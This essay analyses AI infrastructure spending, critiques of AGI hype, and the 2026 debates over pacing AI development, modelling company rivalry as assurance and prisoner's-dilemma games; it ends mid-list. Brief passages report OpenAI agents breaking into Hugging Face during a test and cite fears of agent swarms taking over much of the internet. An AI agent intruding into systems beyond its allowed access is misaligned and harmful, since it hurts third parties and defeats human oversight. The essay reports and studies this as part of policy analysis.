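The largest sums come from companies that were already very profitable. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, leases and energy, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of that.

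The companies have agreed to spend this money but have not yet spent it. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, put the spending so far at over $1 trillion in July, with another $745 billion expected in 2026. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on the Bloomberg count, divides the commitments into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Not all of the commitments are for AI. Meta's total includes parts for consumer devices, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. But the count leaves out existing leases and debt.

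The commitments have grown quickly, and Alphabet's are almost eight times what they were a year earlier. In July 2026 the four companies other than Oracle had commitments of nearly $2.4 trillion, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*. Alphabet had then committed $902 billion and Meta almost $700 billion. By the end of October Meta's commitments were over $800 billion, nearly half of it for data-centre leases that had not yet begun, with payments lasting up to 30 years.

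A long data center lease is legally binding, so a company that signs one has a strong reason to use the building. Its managers will look for products that use a lot of computing, and its researchers will get approval more easily for large training runs than for methods that need few chips. Its executives will have a reason to tell shareholders that demand is coming. The lease continues to shape research even if the people who signed it change their minds about AGI.

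AI companies also have something like the chip industry's roadmap. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power to train it. In their simplest formula, the error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computing used efficiently. Ten times as much computing therefore reduces the error by about 11%, and a hundred times as much reduces it by about 21%.

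A laboratory can use such a rule to decide how many chips it needs for a better model, and a chip maker can use it to plan a factory. SpaceX cites "well-established scaling laws" when it tells investors that each new generation of models needs exponentially more computing. But Kaplan and colleagues measured prediction error, so people had to make their own assumptions about the error at which a model becomes AGI and how much customers would pay for it.

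### Deep hype

Some critics think that the promise of AGI influences investment more than the evidence justifies. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype from "deep hype". Ordinary hype rises around a new product and usually ends in disappointment within a few years. Deep hype is built on promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so it is nearly impossible to check and can attract money for much longer.

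The paper is a work of theory that identifies nine kinds of uncertainty in public statements by leading figures in AI. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on regulation, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. On this account, the uncertainty is useful to the people raising money, because promoters of a general technology can move from curing diseases to office work or energy research when one application disappoints. A drug such as insulin, by contrast, has one clear purpose, so everyone can see if it fails.

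Belsunces Gonçalves gives venture capital a central role. Venture investors expect to lose money on many companies and hope that a few will grow enormously, so they prefer a small chance of a vast market to a good chance of a modest one. They therefore encourage founders to make big promises. Altman spent much of his career as a venture investor, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up.

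The idea of deep hype fits some promises better than others. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days would end in early 2030 and five thousand in 2038, so the forecast will be hard to prove wrong for a long time. But Legg in 2011 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Belsunces Gonçalves sees the variety of dates as protecting the promise from failure. That may be true for the industry as a whole, but each person who names a date still risks being proved wrong.

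Belsunces Gonçalves and the AI Now Institute also criticise a reported agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profits. This is a strange definition of intelligence, although unlike most others it can be checked against financial accounts.

Parts of the argument are already out of date. Belsunces Gonçalves compares AGI to nuclear fusion, always just out of reach, and says deep hype often brings no tangible progress. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures and taken over much of the programming at the companies that build them. This progress may not amount to AGI, but investors no longer have to rely on promises alone.

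### Research that the AGI goal may displace

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a future machine will solve every problem, almost any sacrifice now can seem justified. The institute's main example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who argued that people are too poorly organised to stop climate change, so it is better to build data centres and let advanced AI find a solution. The institute objects that his argument hides the political part of the problem, such as international cooperation and housing people who have lost their homes. It also fears that governments will neglect the effects of today's AI and see less need to fund ordinary science.

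The institute cites a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence as evidence that the promise goes beyond what experts believe. Of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is good evidence that researchers did not share the companies' confidence at the time, but weaker evidence about how far away AGI is, because developers have changed their approaches as well as scaling them up. A researcher could have been right that larger models would not be enough and still been surprised by what better-trained models could do in 2026.

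The institute also relied on scholars who argued that large models can only rearrange what people have made. The mathematical proofs of 2026 contradict this. The institute's complaint about definitions has held up better, since companies still use "AGI" to mean different things and choose many of the tests they use to measure progress.

The institute's historical example is the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American government spent $1 billion from 1983. Officials hoped for intelligent military machines and worried about Japanese competition. The institute describes the programme as a universally acknowledged failure that relied on more computing power and data instead of new science. The programme did miss its goals for machine intelligence, but it supported parallel computers and early self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University. Money raised on expectations that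 aren't met can still fund useful work, though this doesn't show that the money was well spent.

In *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement, because researchers with quite different aims can all say they are working towards AGI. They argue that it also encourages bad science, since nobody can test progress towards an undefined goal, and that it lets developers postpone hard decisions about what a system is for and whom it should serve by saying the system will do everything. They want researchers to state specific goals, pursue several at once and let more people help choose them.

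The critics disagree somewhat about what is being lost. Belsunces Gonçalves mentions work on biased algorithms, environmental damage and lost jobs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more concerned with research on well-defined scientific and social problems. None of them measures how much of this research would have happened if companies had never adopted AGI as a goal. Their analyses of statements, definitions and arguments can show that the goal is vague, but not that it has displaced better research.

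Other studies give some indirect support. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Joel Klinger and colleagues, 2020) analysed papers and found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped widening, and that companies worked on a narrower range than universities. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) reported that about 70% of new American AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Both trends would appear if a few companies' goals dominated the field, but also if deep learning worked unusually well and companies paid higher salaries, whether or not anyone believed in AGI.

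AlphaFold complicates the critics' argument. It predicts the shapes of proteins, a specific task with a clear test, and it won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind built it with money that the promise of AGI had helped attract. That promise can therefore increase total research as well as redirect it, and a study of displacement would have to count both effects.

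A study could compare research groups that applied for similar grants before and after funders made AGI a priority. It could also track what happened to the fields that scientists left when they joined AGI companies. If other people soon took up the work, little was lost. The critics would have much better evidence if those fields shrank while important problems in them remained unsolved.

### Progress and revenue as a rival explanation

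A simpler explanation for the investment is that AI keeps improving and customers pay for it. The timing of much of the investment fits this explanation. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when few people outside the field had used a language model. It announced a $10 billion partnership in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Claims about AGI were about as ambitious in 2019 as in 2023, so the increase in investment came mainly from what the models could do and how many people wanted to use them.

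Many pioneers of neural networks did not expect a singularity either. Geoffrey Hinton wanted to understand how the brain learns, and until about 2023 he thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long rejected predictions that AI will suddenly take off. A Canadian research institute supported their work in the 2000s, when most of the field had lost interest in neural networks. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought their company the following year.

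This history is strong evidence against the idea that belief in a singularity produced modern AI, but weaker evidence against the idea that belief affected how fast companies scaled it up. Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students and later a founder of OpenAI, did believe in AGI. Google researchers invented the transformer while working on translation, but OpenAI was quicker to bet on making such models very large. The people who discovered that neural networks worked held different beliefs from those who spent heavily on them before there was much revenue.

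Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which had no product for sale. By March 2025, investors valued it at $30 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the AI Now Institute cites. Revenue cannot explain their investment, though Sutskever's record as a scientist may have motivated them more than a belief in superintelligence.

A company's revenue can also depend on the expectations of its customers' investors. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity that includes about 325,000 NVIDIA chips. That is $15 billion a year, almost five times what SpaceX's whole AI business earned in 2025. A SpaceX investor can reasonably treat this as real revenue, but Anthropic pays partly with money from its own investors, who hope for much more powerful AI, and it uses some of its computing to develop its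 next models. To find out how much demand exists without that hope, an analyst would have to trace the money to the people and businesses that pay to use AI and see whether they keep paying.

The contract also shows some caution, since either company can end it with 90 days' notice after the first three months. A customer sure that it would need more and more computing would have less reason to want this option, though the option also lets SpaceX take the chips back for its own models.

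The size of an investment alone says little about what the investor believes. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion. If AI develops in an ordinary way, its future profits are worth $80 billion today, and if AGI arrives, they are worth $1,000 billion. If *p* is the probability of AGI, the project is worth building when:

80(1 − p) + 1,000p > 100

This is true if *p* is greater than about 2.2%. A company could therefore build the data centre because of AGI even if it thought AGI very unlikely. If the ordinary profits were worth $105 billion instead, the company would build it even if *p* were zero, so an outside observer couldn't tell from the data centre alone whether it was built because of AGI.

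The most useful evidence would be the forecasts that managers showed their boards before signing the leases. These would show whether managers expected the projects to make money from ordinary growth in cloud computing and business software, or only if AI replaced a large share of human work. Only in the second case did the investment depend on the promise of AGI. Companies rarely publish such forecasts, but a court case or a bankruptcy could make them public.

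Researchers could also compare how investors react on days when an executive makes a striking claim about AGI, without releasing a model or any sales figures, and on days when a company reports unexpectedly high revenue or test results. If prices and funding moved only after the revenue or test results, the rival explanation would look much stronger. Researchers would need to choose the dates carefully, because executives often make their boldest claims just before a product launch or a funding round.

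Belief and measurement are easiest to tell apart when they disagree, as they did in telecommunications in the late 1990s. Many executives and officials repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean more than twelvefold growth a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T examined the available data and found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Investors still preferred the faster figure for a few years, and companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use. Many of these companies went bankrupt after 2000.

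AI has not yet had such a clear test, because the models and the promises have been improving together. One may come if revenue disappoints. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Oracle was already doing so before them and expects to stop by 2028, with help until then from suppliers' credit and customers' advance payments. If revenue falls behind these plans and the companies cut their spending, they were mostly following the market. If they instead sign still larger leases and justify them by the approach of AGI, the promise will be the better explanation for their spending.

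## When belief in a race makes the race real

A company that signs a thirty-year lease for a data centre also changes what its rivals expect. They may sign leases of their own to avoid falling behind, whether or not they share its view of AGI. Expectations can therefore speed up AI development through competition as well as investment. If each company thinks the others will race to build superhuman AI, each has a reason to race, even if they would all prefer to go slowly.

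Merton, the sociologist who thought that most discoveries are multiples, described this kind of process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His main example was a sound bank in 1932. A false rumour spreads that the bank cannot repay its depositors. Banks lend out most of their deposits, so when all the worried customers try to withdraw their savings at once, the bank fails and the rumour becomes true. Merton also applied the idea to war. Two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each arms itself in response to the other's moves, and the expectation of war helps to cause one.

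Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for beliefs that are false at the start. If the bank had already been insolvent, the run would only have made it fail sooner. By this definition, belief in an AI race is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the companies would not have raced without it.

He didn't think telling people the truth would be enough to break the cycle. Bank runs became rare in the United States after the government began insuring deposits in 1934, because depositors who are sure of being repaid don't have to care what other depositors believe.

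### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini make a similar argument about AGI. They divide the people who debate its future into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt that it can or will. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider the change inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, consider it likely. Among the sceptics, Modis makes long-range forecasts but expects growth to level off, whereas the philosopher Margaret Boden doubts that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

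Fisher and Severini think that the strong position requires certainty on several questions that technical knowledge cannot settle, such as whether past trends will continue. But people who hold this position see an enormous advantage in being first, so they do everything they can to build AGI before anyone else. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They hope that more modesty about forecasts would give governments and companies room to choose.

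The belief can also spread less obviously, through surveys of experts. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on such surveys instead. But many of the experts had attended conferences on AGI, so their answers may have contained the same assumptions. When officials are given the results as a probability, the belief can look like independent evidence.

This is an argument about incentives, and Fisher and Severini do not measure how much those incentives sped up anyone's work. It also gives too much weight to certainty. A company that puts the chance of AGI at 10%, but expects the winner to take most of the market, has nearly as much reason to hurry as a company that has no doubts. Less confident forecasts might therefore not slow anyone down. Companies' beliefs about the prize and about their rivals probably matter more, and a simple game can separate the two.

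### A game between two companies

Suppose two equally strong companies each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them. Its rival faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both pause, perhaps because they have time to make their models safe. A company that pauses alone loses its customers and gets nothing. If *q* is the probability that the rival pauses, the company can expect:

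Pausing: 4q

Racing: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Pausing is better only if *q* is greater than two-thirds. If each company thinks the other is 60% likely to pause, racing is worth 2.6 and pausing 2.4, so both race and each gets 2. If each puts the chance at 70%, pausing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so both pause and each gets 4. The companies want the same things in both cases, so the race results only from their pessimism. Afterwards each can cite the other's behaviour as proof that its pessimism was justified, just as the depositors could cite the failed bank.

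Game theorists call this an assurance game. Cooperation becomes harder with more players. If a company needs all four of its rivals to pause, and they decide independently, each must be about 90% likely to pause for the chance that all four do to reach two-thirds. Each company also has to guess what the others believe about it. A company that would gladly pause may race because it suspects its rivals don't trust it to pause.

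Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*q*, which is more than 4*q* whatever *q* is. Even a company that was certain its rival would pause would race, because 5 is better than 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both companies again end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Reassurance would not help, because pessimism about the rival is no longer the cause.

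In the assurance game, an inspector who reports honestly on what each company is doing may be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs. If a law takes 2 points from any company that races, a company that races alone gets 3 points, and companies that race together get none. Pausing is then at least as good as racing, whatever the rival does. Such a law works like deposit insurance, since companies no longer need to trust each other.

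Repeated dealings can also help companies keep an agreement. Suppose a company that breaks an agreement in the prisoner's dilemma gains one extra point, but its rival then races in every later round. The company loses two points in each of those rounds, so it does at least as well by keeping the agreement if the chance of another round is at least one in three after each round.

The payoff for racing alone depends partly on what people believe about the singularity. If AI improves steadily, a lead of a few months may be worth a few months of extra sales. If an intelligence explosion is coming, the leader might stay ahead for good, so the prize is much larger and rivals may have no later round in which to retaliate. Belief in an intelligence explosion can therefore turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Belief still causes the race in that case, but the belief is about the technology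 rather than the rival.

Fear of superintelligence should have the opposite effect. If any company's racing would kill everyone, a company gains nothing by winning, and it should pause if its rival might pause too. People who race must therefore think catastrophe is avoidable, or that their own participation makes it less likely.

### The missile gap

States have raced against rivals whose progress they misjudged. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket its engineers had designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960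 presidential campaign.

The missile gap was in America's favour. Using satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies estimated in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, and even that was probably too high. Kennedy had already sped up American missile production by then. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

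The Soviet Union then built up its own forces, and by 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The prediction of a large Soviet arsenal came true about a decade late, partly because the Americans had acted on it. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to build missiles, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The false belief in a missile gap helped start the American build-up, but other interests kept it going after the government knew that the gap did not exist. The air force wanted even more missiles, and Congress was unlikely to accept far fewer.

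The atomic bomb has a similar history. Many of the physicists who worked on it feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Nearly all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the war against Japan was another reason to continue, and they tested the first bomb in July.

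Both cases suggest that correcting a mistake about a rival may come too late to stop a country that has already built factories, hired staff and made political promises. AI companies and governments face a similar problem, because they can test the models a rival releases but have to guess at what it has not released.

However, more information does not always make a race safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modelled several teams that can go faster by taking less care, and found that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, whereas a team that knows nothing may stay careful. Satellite photographs reassured the Americans because the rival turned out to be far behind, but an AI laboratory that could see inside a competitor might find that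 the two are only a few weeks apart.

### The language of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. It encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them", makes open discussion of risks harder, and may persuade rivals that they have to race too. In an actual race, competitors may also neglect safety or come into conflict, and the winner may gain too much power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended describing AI as a shared project and asked researchers to speak up against the language of a race.

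Their warning fits the assurance game well. A speech that presents a rival as determined to win lowers *q*, and even a small fall can tip both sides into racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the language would accomplish little. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not measure the effect of such language, which would be difficult because politicians talk most about races when there is real competition.

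Even people who want more caution use the word "race". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top" and explains how it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is an example of competition improving safety, though the only evidence for it is his own account.

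Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is drawing other companies into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If those safety practices are inadequate, as he believes, this is a bad trade.

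### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who warned about AI companies when he left Anthropic in September, linked the danger to competition. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in an interview with *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). He gave up his Anthropic shares to leave, which makes his sincerity easier to believe but does not show that he was right about the danger.

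Some colleagues who stayed did not dispute the warning. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Amodei's reason for continuing is that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He also argues that a careful company at the front makes the whole industry safer than it would be without that company.

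The argument for staying in the race depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped. If its rivals would continue at the same speed with less care, staying reduces the danger. If they are hurrying partly because Anthropic is close behind or ahead of them, its presence adds to the pressure it cites as a reason to stay. Several companies can sincerely give the same explanation, each seeing the others as the reason it cannot stop, even if none of them thinks the race is a good idea.

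### The open letter and the September plan

Staff at several companies tried to deal with this problem together by publishing a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. It asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

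The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a prisoner's dilemma, but the statement fits an assurance game equally well. In both games, a company that pauses alone gets the worst result, and everyone prefers a joint pause to a joint race. A company in either game could therefore sincerely ask the government to slow everyone down.

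The letter called for a way to slow AI development but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In its endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI likewise said only that AI development might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would need to pace it.

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this point had arrived by September, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before AI reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

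Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone. In the two-company game, evaluators make it easier for rivals to trust a promise to pause, but they do not make a pause profitable.

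*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Musk would never agree to one. Musk's reply does not prove Giansiracusa wrong, since Musk gave up nothing by making it. But confident predictions like Giansiracusa's can influence the outcome, because a company that believes them has no reason to pause.

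On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord may improve safety practices, but a company can keep every such promise without slowing down.

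### Regulatory capture and the antitrust suit

Amodei's November essay proposed legislation to make some of these steps compulsory. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a government agency could extend that period. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. According to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the proposal got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

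David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies get rules written for their benefit. He had already described the alarm in September as a political ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

The charge of regulatory capture should be taken seriously, because a company that is already ahead can benefit from a rule that slows everyone, and a rich company can pay for audits more easily than a new competitor. Karpf, who favours regulation and doesn't consider any AI future inevitable, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked to slow it down. He concludes that the industry shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself.

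Other parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Companies that want convenient rules usually ask for protection from lawsuits and for one weak national law that overrides stricter state laws. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from liability. Coxon gave up his shares, which also counts against the suggestion that his resignation was staged. People can be both self-interested and sincerely afraid, and in both versions of the game even a selfish company would prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

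Antitrust law is also an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers usually end up paying more for less. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) answered that the companies wanted to suspend the law to "form a cartel".

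On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers treat the leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Praising the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement, especially if nobody slows down. Still, the suit makes it riskier for companies to give each other the assurances that an assurance game requires. An act of Congress would avoid this problem because each company would be obeying the government rather than a deal with its competitors.

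### What has slowed down

Two companies have reported delays in training. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause the training of its own models. In November Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

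These delays refute the claim that competition leaves a company no choice at all. In the game, a company that pauses alone gets 0, but a real company loses much less from a short pause. Anthropic postponed the training in the same month that it sold shares to the public, so fear of investors did not prevent the delay either. Neither case shows that a company could stop for a year. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much a pause delays the next model, because researchers can keep preparing for training while they wait.

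Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to the pressure on companies to keep pace.

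Suppose Anthropic finished such a model every three months. A 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of this research about 15% of the time. The research would slow by less than that, because the previous model would still be available. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, each new model could help for at most a month before the next one replaced it. The difference between what Anthropic does alone and what it wants the law to require is therefore large.

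The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. He argues that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can control, six waits of 14 days would delay the catastrophe by 84 days. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do.

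Supporters and opponents of Häggström's position, "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", argued about it in November. In the two-company game, stopping alone gains nothing unless it changes what the rival does. Supporters can answer that it might, because a company that gave up billions of dollars would be much more convincing than one that published an essay. Its rivals or the government might then expect others to stop as well. If the others did not stop, the world would have lost whatever safety the company was adding. The size of that loss depends on whether the company's models are really safer than its competitors'.

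The events of 2026 do not show whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Their leaders say they would slow down if the others did. Companies in either game would say this, but those in a prisoner's dilemma would then break the agreement. To tell the difference, someone would have to observe a company that knew its rivals had paused, and no company has yet been in that position.

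The prisoner's dilemma is a more plausible description of competition between states than between companies. A military lead may be worth more than a commercial one, no court can fine a great power, and governments are unlikely to give a rival's inspectors free access to their laboratories. Dafoe's argument that competition removes choices is strongest here. Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking an agreement with it. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This could correct some false beliefs about the other side, but it would not limit what either can build.

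Amodei says the risks of AI depend heavily on people's choices, but he also calls a halt to its development "infeasible and undesirable". These statements are consistent if people can choose how fast and how carefully to build AI but not whether somebody builds it. He gives several reasons why a halt would be undesirable. His claim that it is infeasible rests largely on a prediction about what other people would do, and they may be making the same prediction about him.

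Anthropic plans to begin the postponed training in January 2027 and says it will wait longer if its safety work is not ready. If competitors announce their own delays before then, each will have more reason to expect the others to wait. But if they use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, the next company that considers a delay will know that Anthropic fell behind by waiting.

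## What the public is told about AI's future and how it responds

The pace of AI development depends on voters as well as companies, because a government can make every company delay its work at the same time. Critics of inevitability claims fear that voters won't ask for this if they keep hearing that superhuman AI is coming whatever anyone decides, because they may see no point in voting, protesting or writing to a politician. This fatalism thesis is plausible, but it is true only if people hear such messages, believe them and then give up.

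### Journeys, races and wars

Politicians and executives often talk about AI in metaphors. In *Narrative Frames* (2026), Daniel Stone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that metaphors are especially persuasive when people are worried about a subject and know little about it. Stone sorted 685 common metaphors into 49 "narrative frames" and checked them against 82 earlier studies. Each frame is a familiar story, such as a war or a journey, with its own roles and goals.

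Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, applied an earlier version of the system to about 300,000 words on AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Much of the text came from committee hearings, where legislators question companies, officials, academics and campaigners. Stone used social media comments on these hearings to represent the public.

People from the industry consistently described AI development as a race. In one of Stone's examples, Amodei told American senators about companies that "race to be the first" and recommended testing at regular checkpoints. Stone calls this frame "very techno-determinist" because it assumes that everyone wants the prize and that the race has already started. The frame allows for rules against cheating, but those rules don't help anyone decide whether to race at all, and the public's role is to support its own side.

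Civil servants preferred to describe AI's development as a journey, with progress, milestones and challenges, but seldom said where it was going. Stone thinks legislators believe civil servants and companies are saying much the same thing, although only the companies have said where AI is heading.

Campaigners and academics used many metaphors, and war was among the most common. They disagreed about whether the enemy was AI itself, large companies or particular executives. Stone argues that the audience then supplies its own enemy, usually a foreign power such as China, and wants its own country's companies to win. If so, campaigners who use war metaphors to argue for stricter rules are helping the companies they want to restrain.

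Some metaphors for AI progress leave out the people who build it. In an example Stone took from the European Parliament, a "steady stream of AI progress surges forward" and society must prepare for a flood. A listener who is worried about the flood has nobody to hold responsible.

Stone's account of how each group talks is better supported than his account of how that talk affects the public, which he inferred without testing. According to Diffusion's *Narrative Frames*, a web page from the research firm Stone works with, the sample contained 862 coded passages in 248,293 words, or about one every 288 words. The coders' agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Many researchers want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions, so the exact ranking of the frames is uncertain.

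He relies partly on an experiment in which about 500 people read about crime in a city. They were more likely to want stronger policing if the text described crime as a beast, and social reform if it described crime as a virus. But when Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with some changes, they found that the metaphor made no difference. The effect is therefore too unreliable to assume it also occurs with AI.

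Later surveys suggest that the public hasn't simply adopted the industry's view. For Diffusion's *UK Compass*, researchers asked British adults to describe AI in their own words. People mentioned brains, machines, monsters and fakes, and only 2.3% of their descriptions used the journey metaphor. But people can accept a metaphor's assumptions without repeating it, so these descriptions alone don't show whether they care about the race.

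Many Americans want the United States to lead the world in AI, though not passionately. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, 43% considered this extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not very or not at all important. More thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the United States was (12%). Most Americans think AI is already developing too fast, although if Stone were right, the belief that China is ahead should make them want to speed up.

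### Predictions with an "unless"

People who disagree about nearly everything else in AI may still share a way of talking about its future. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared a founding text from each of three camps:

- **The Machine Intelligence Research Institute**, which Yudkowsky co-founded, expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless countries agree on an "off switch" for its development.
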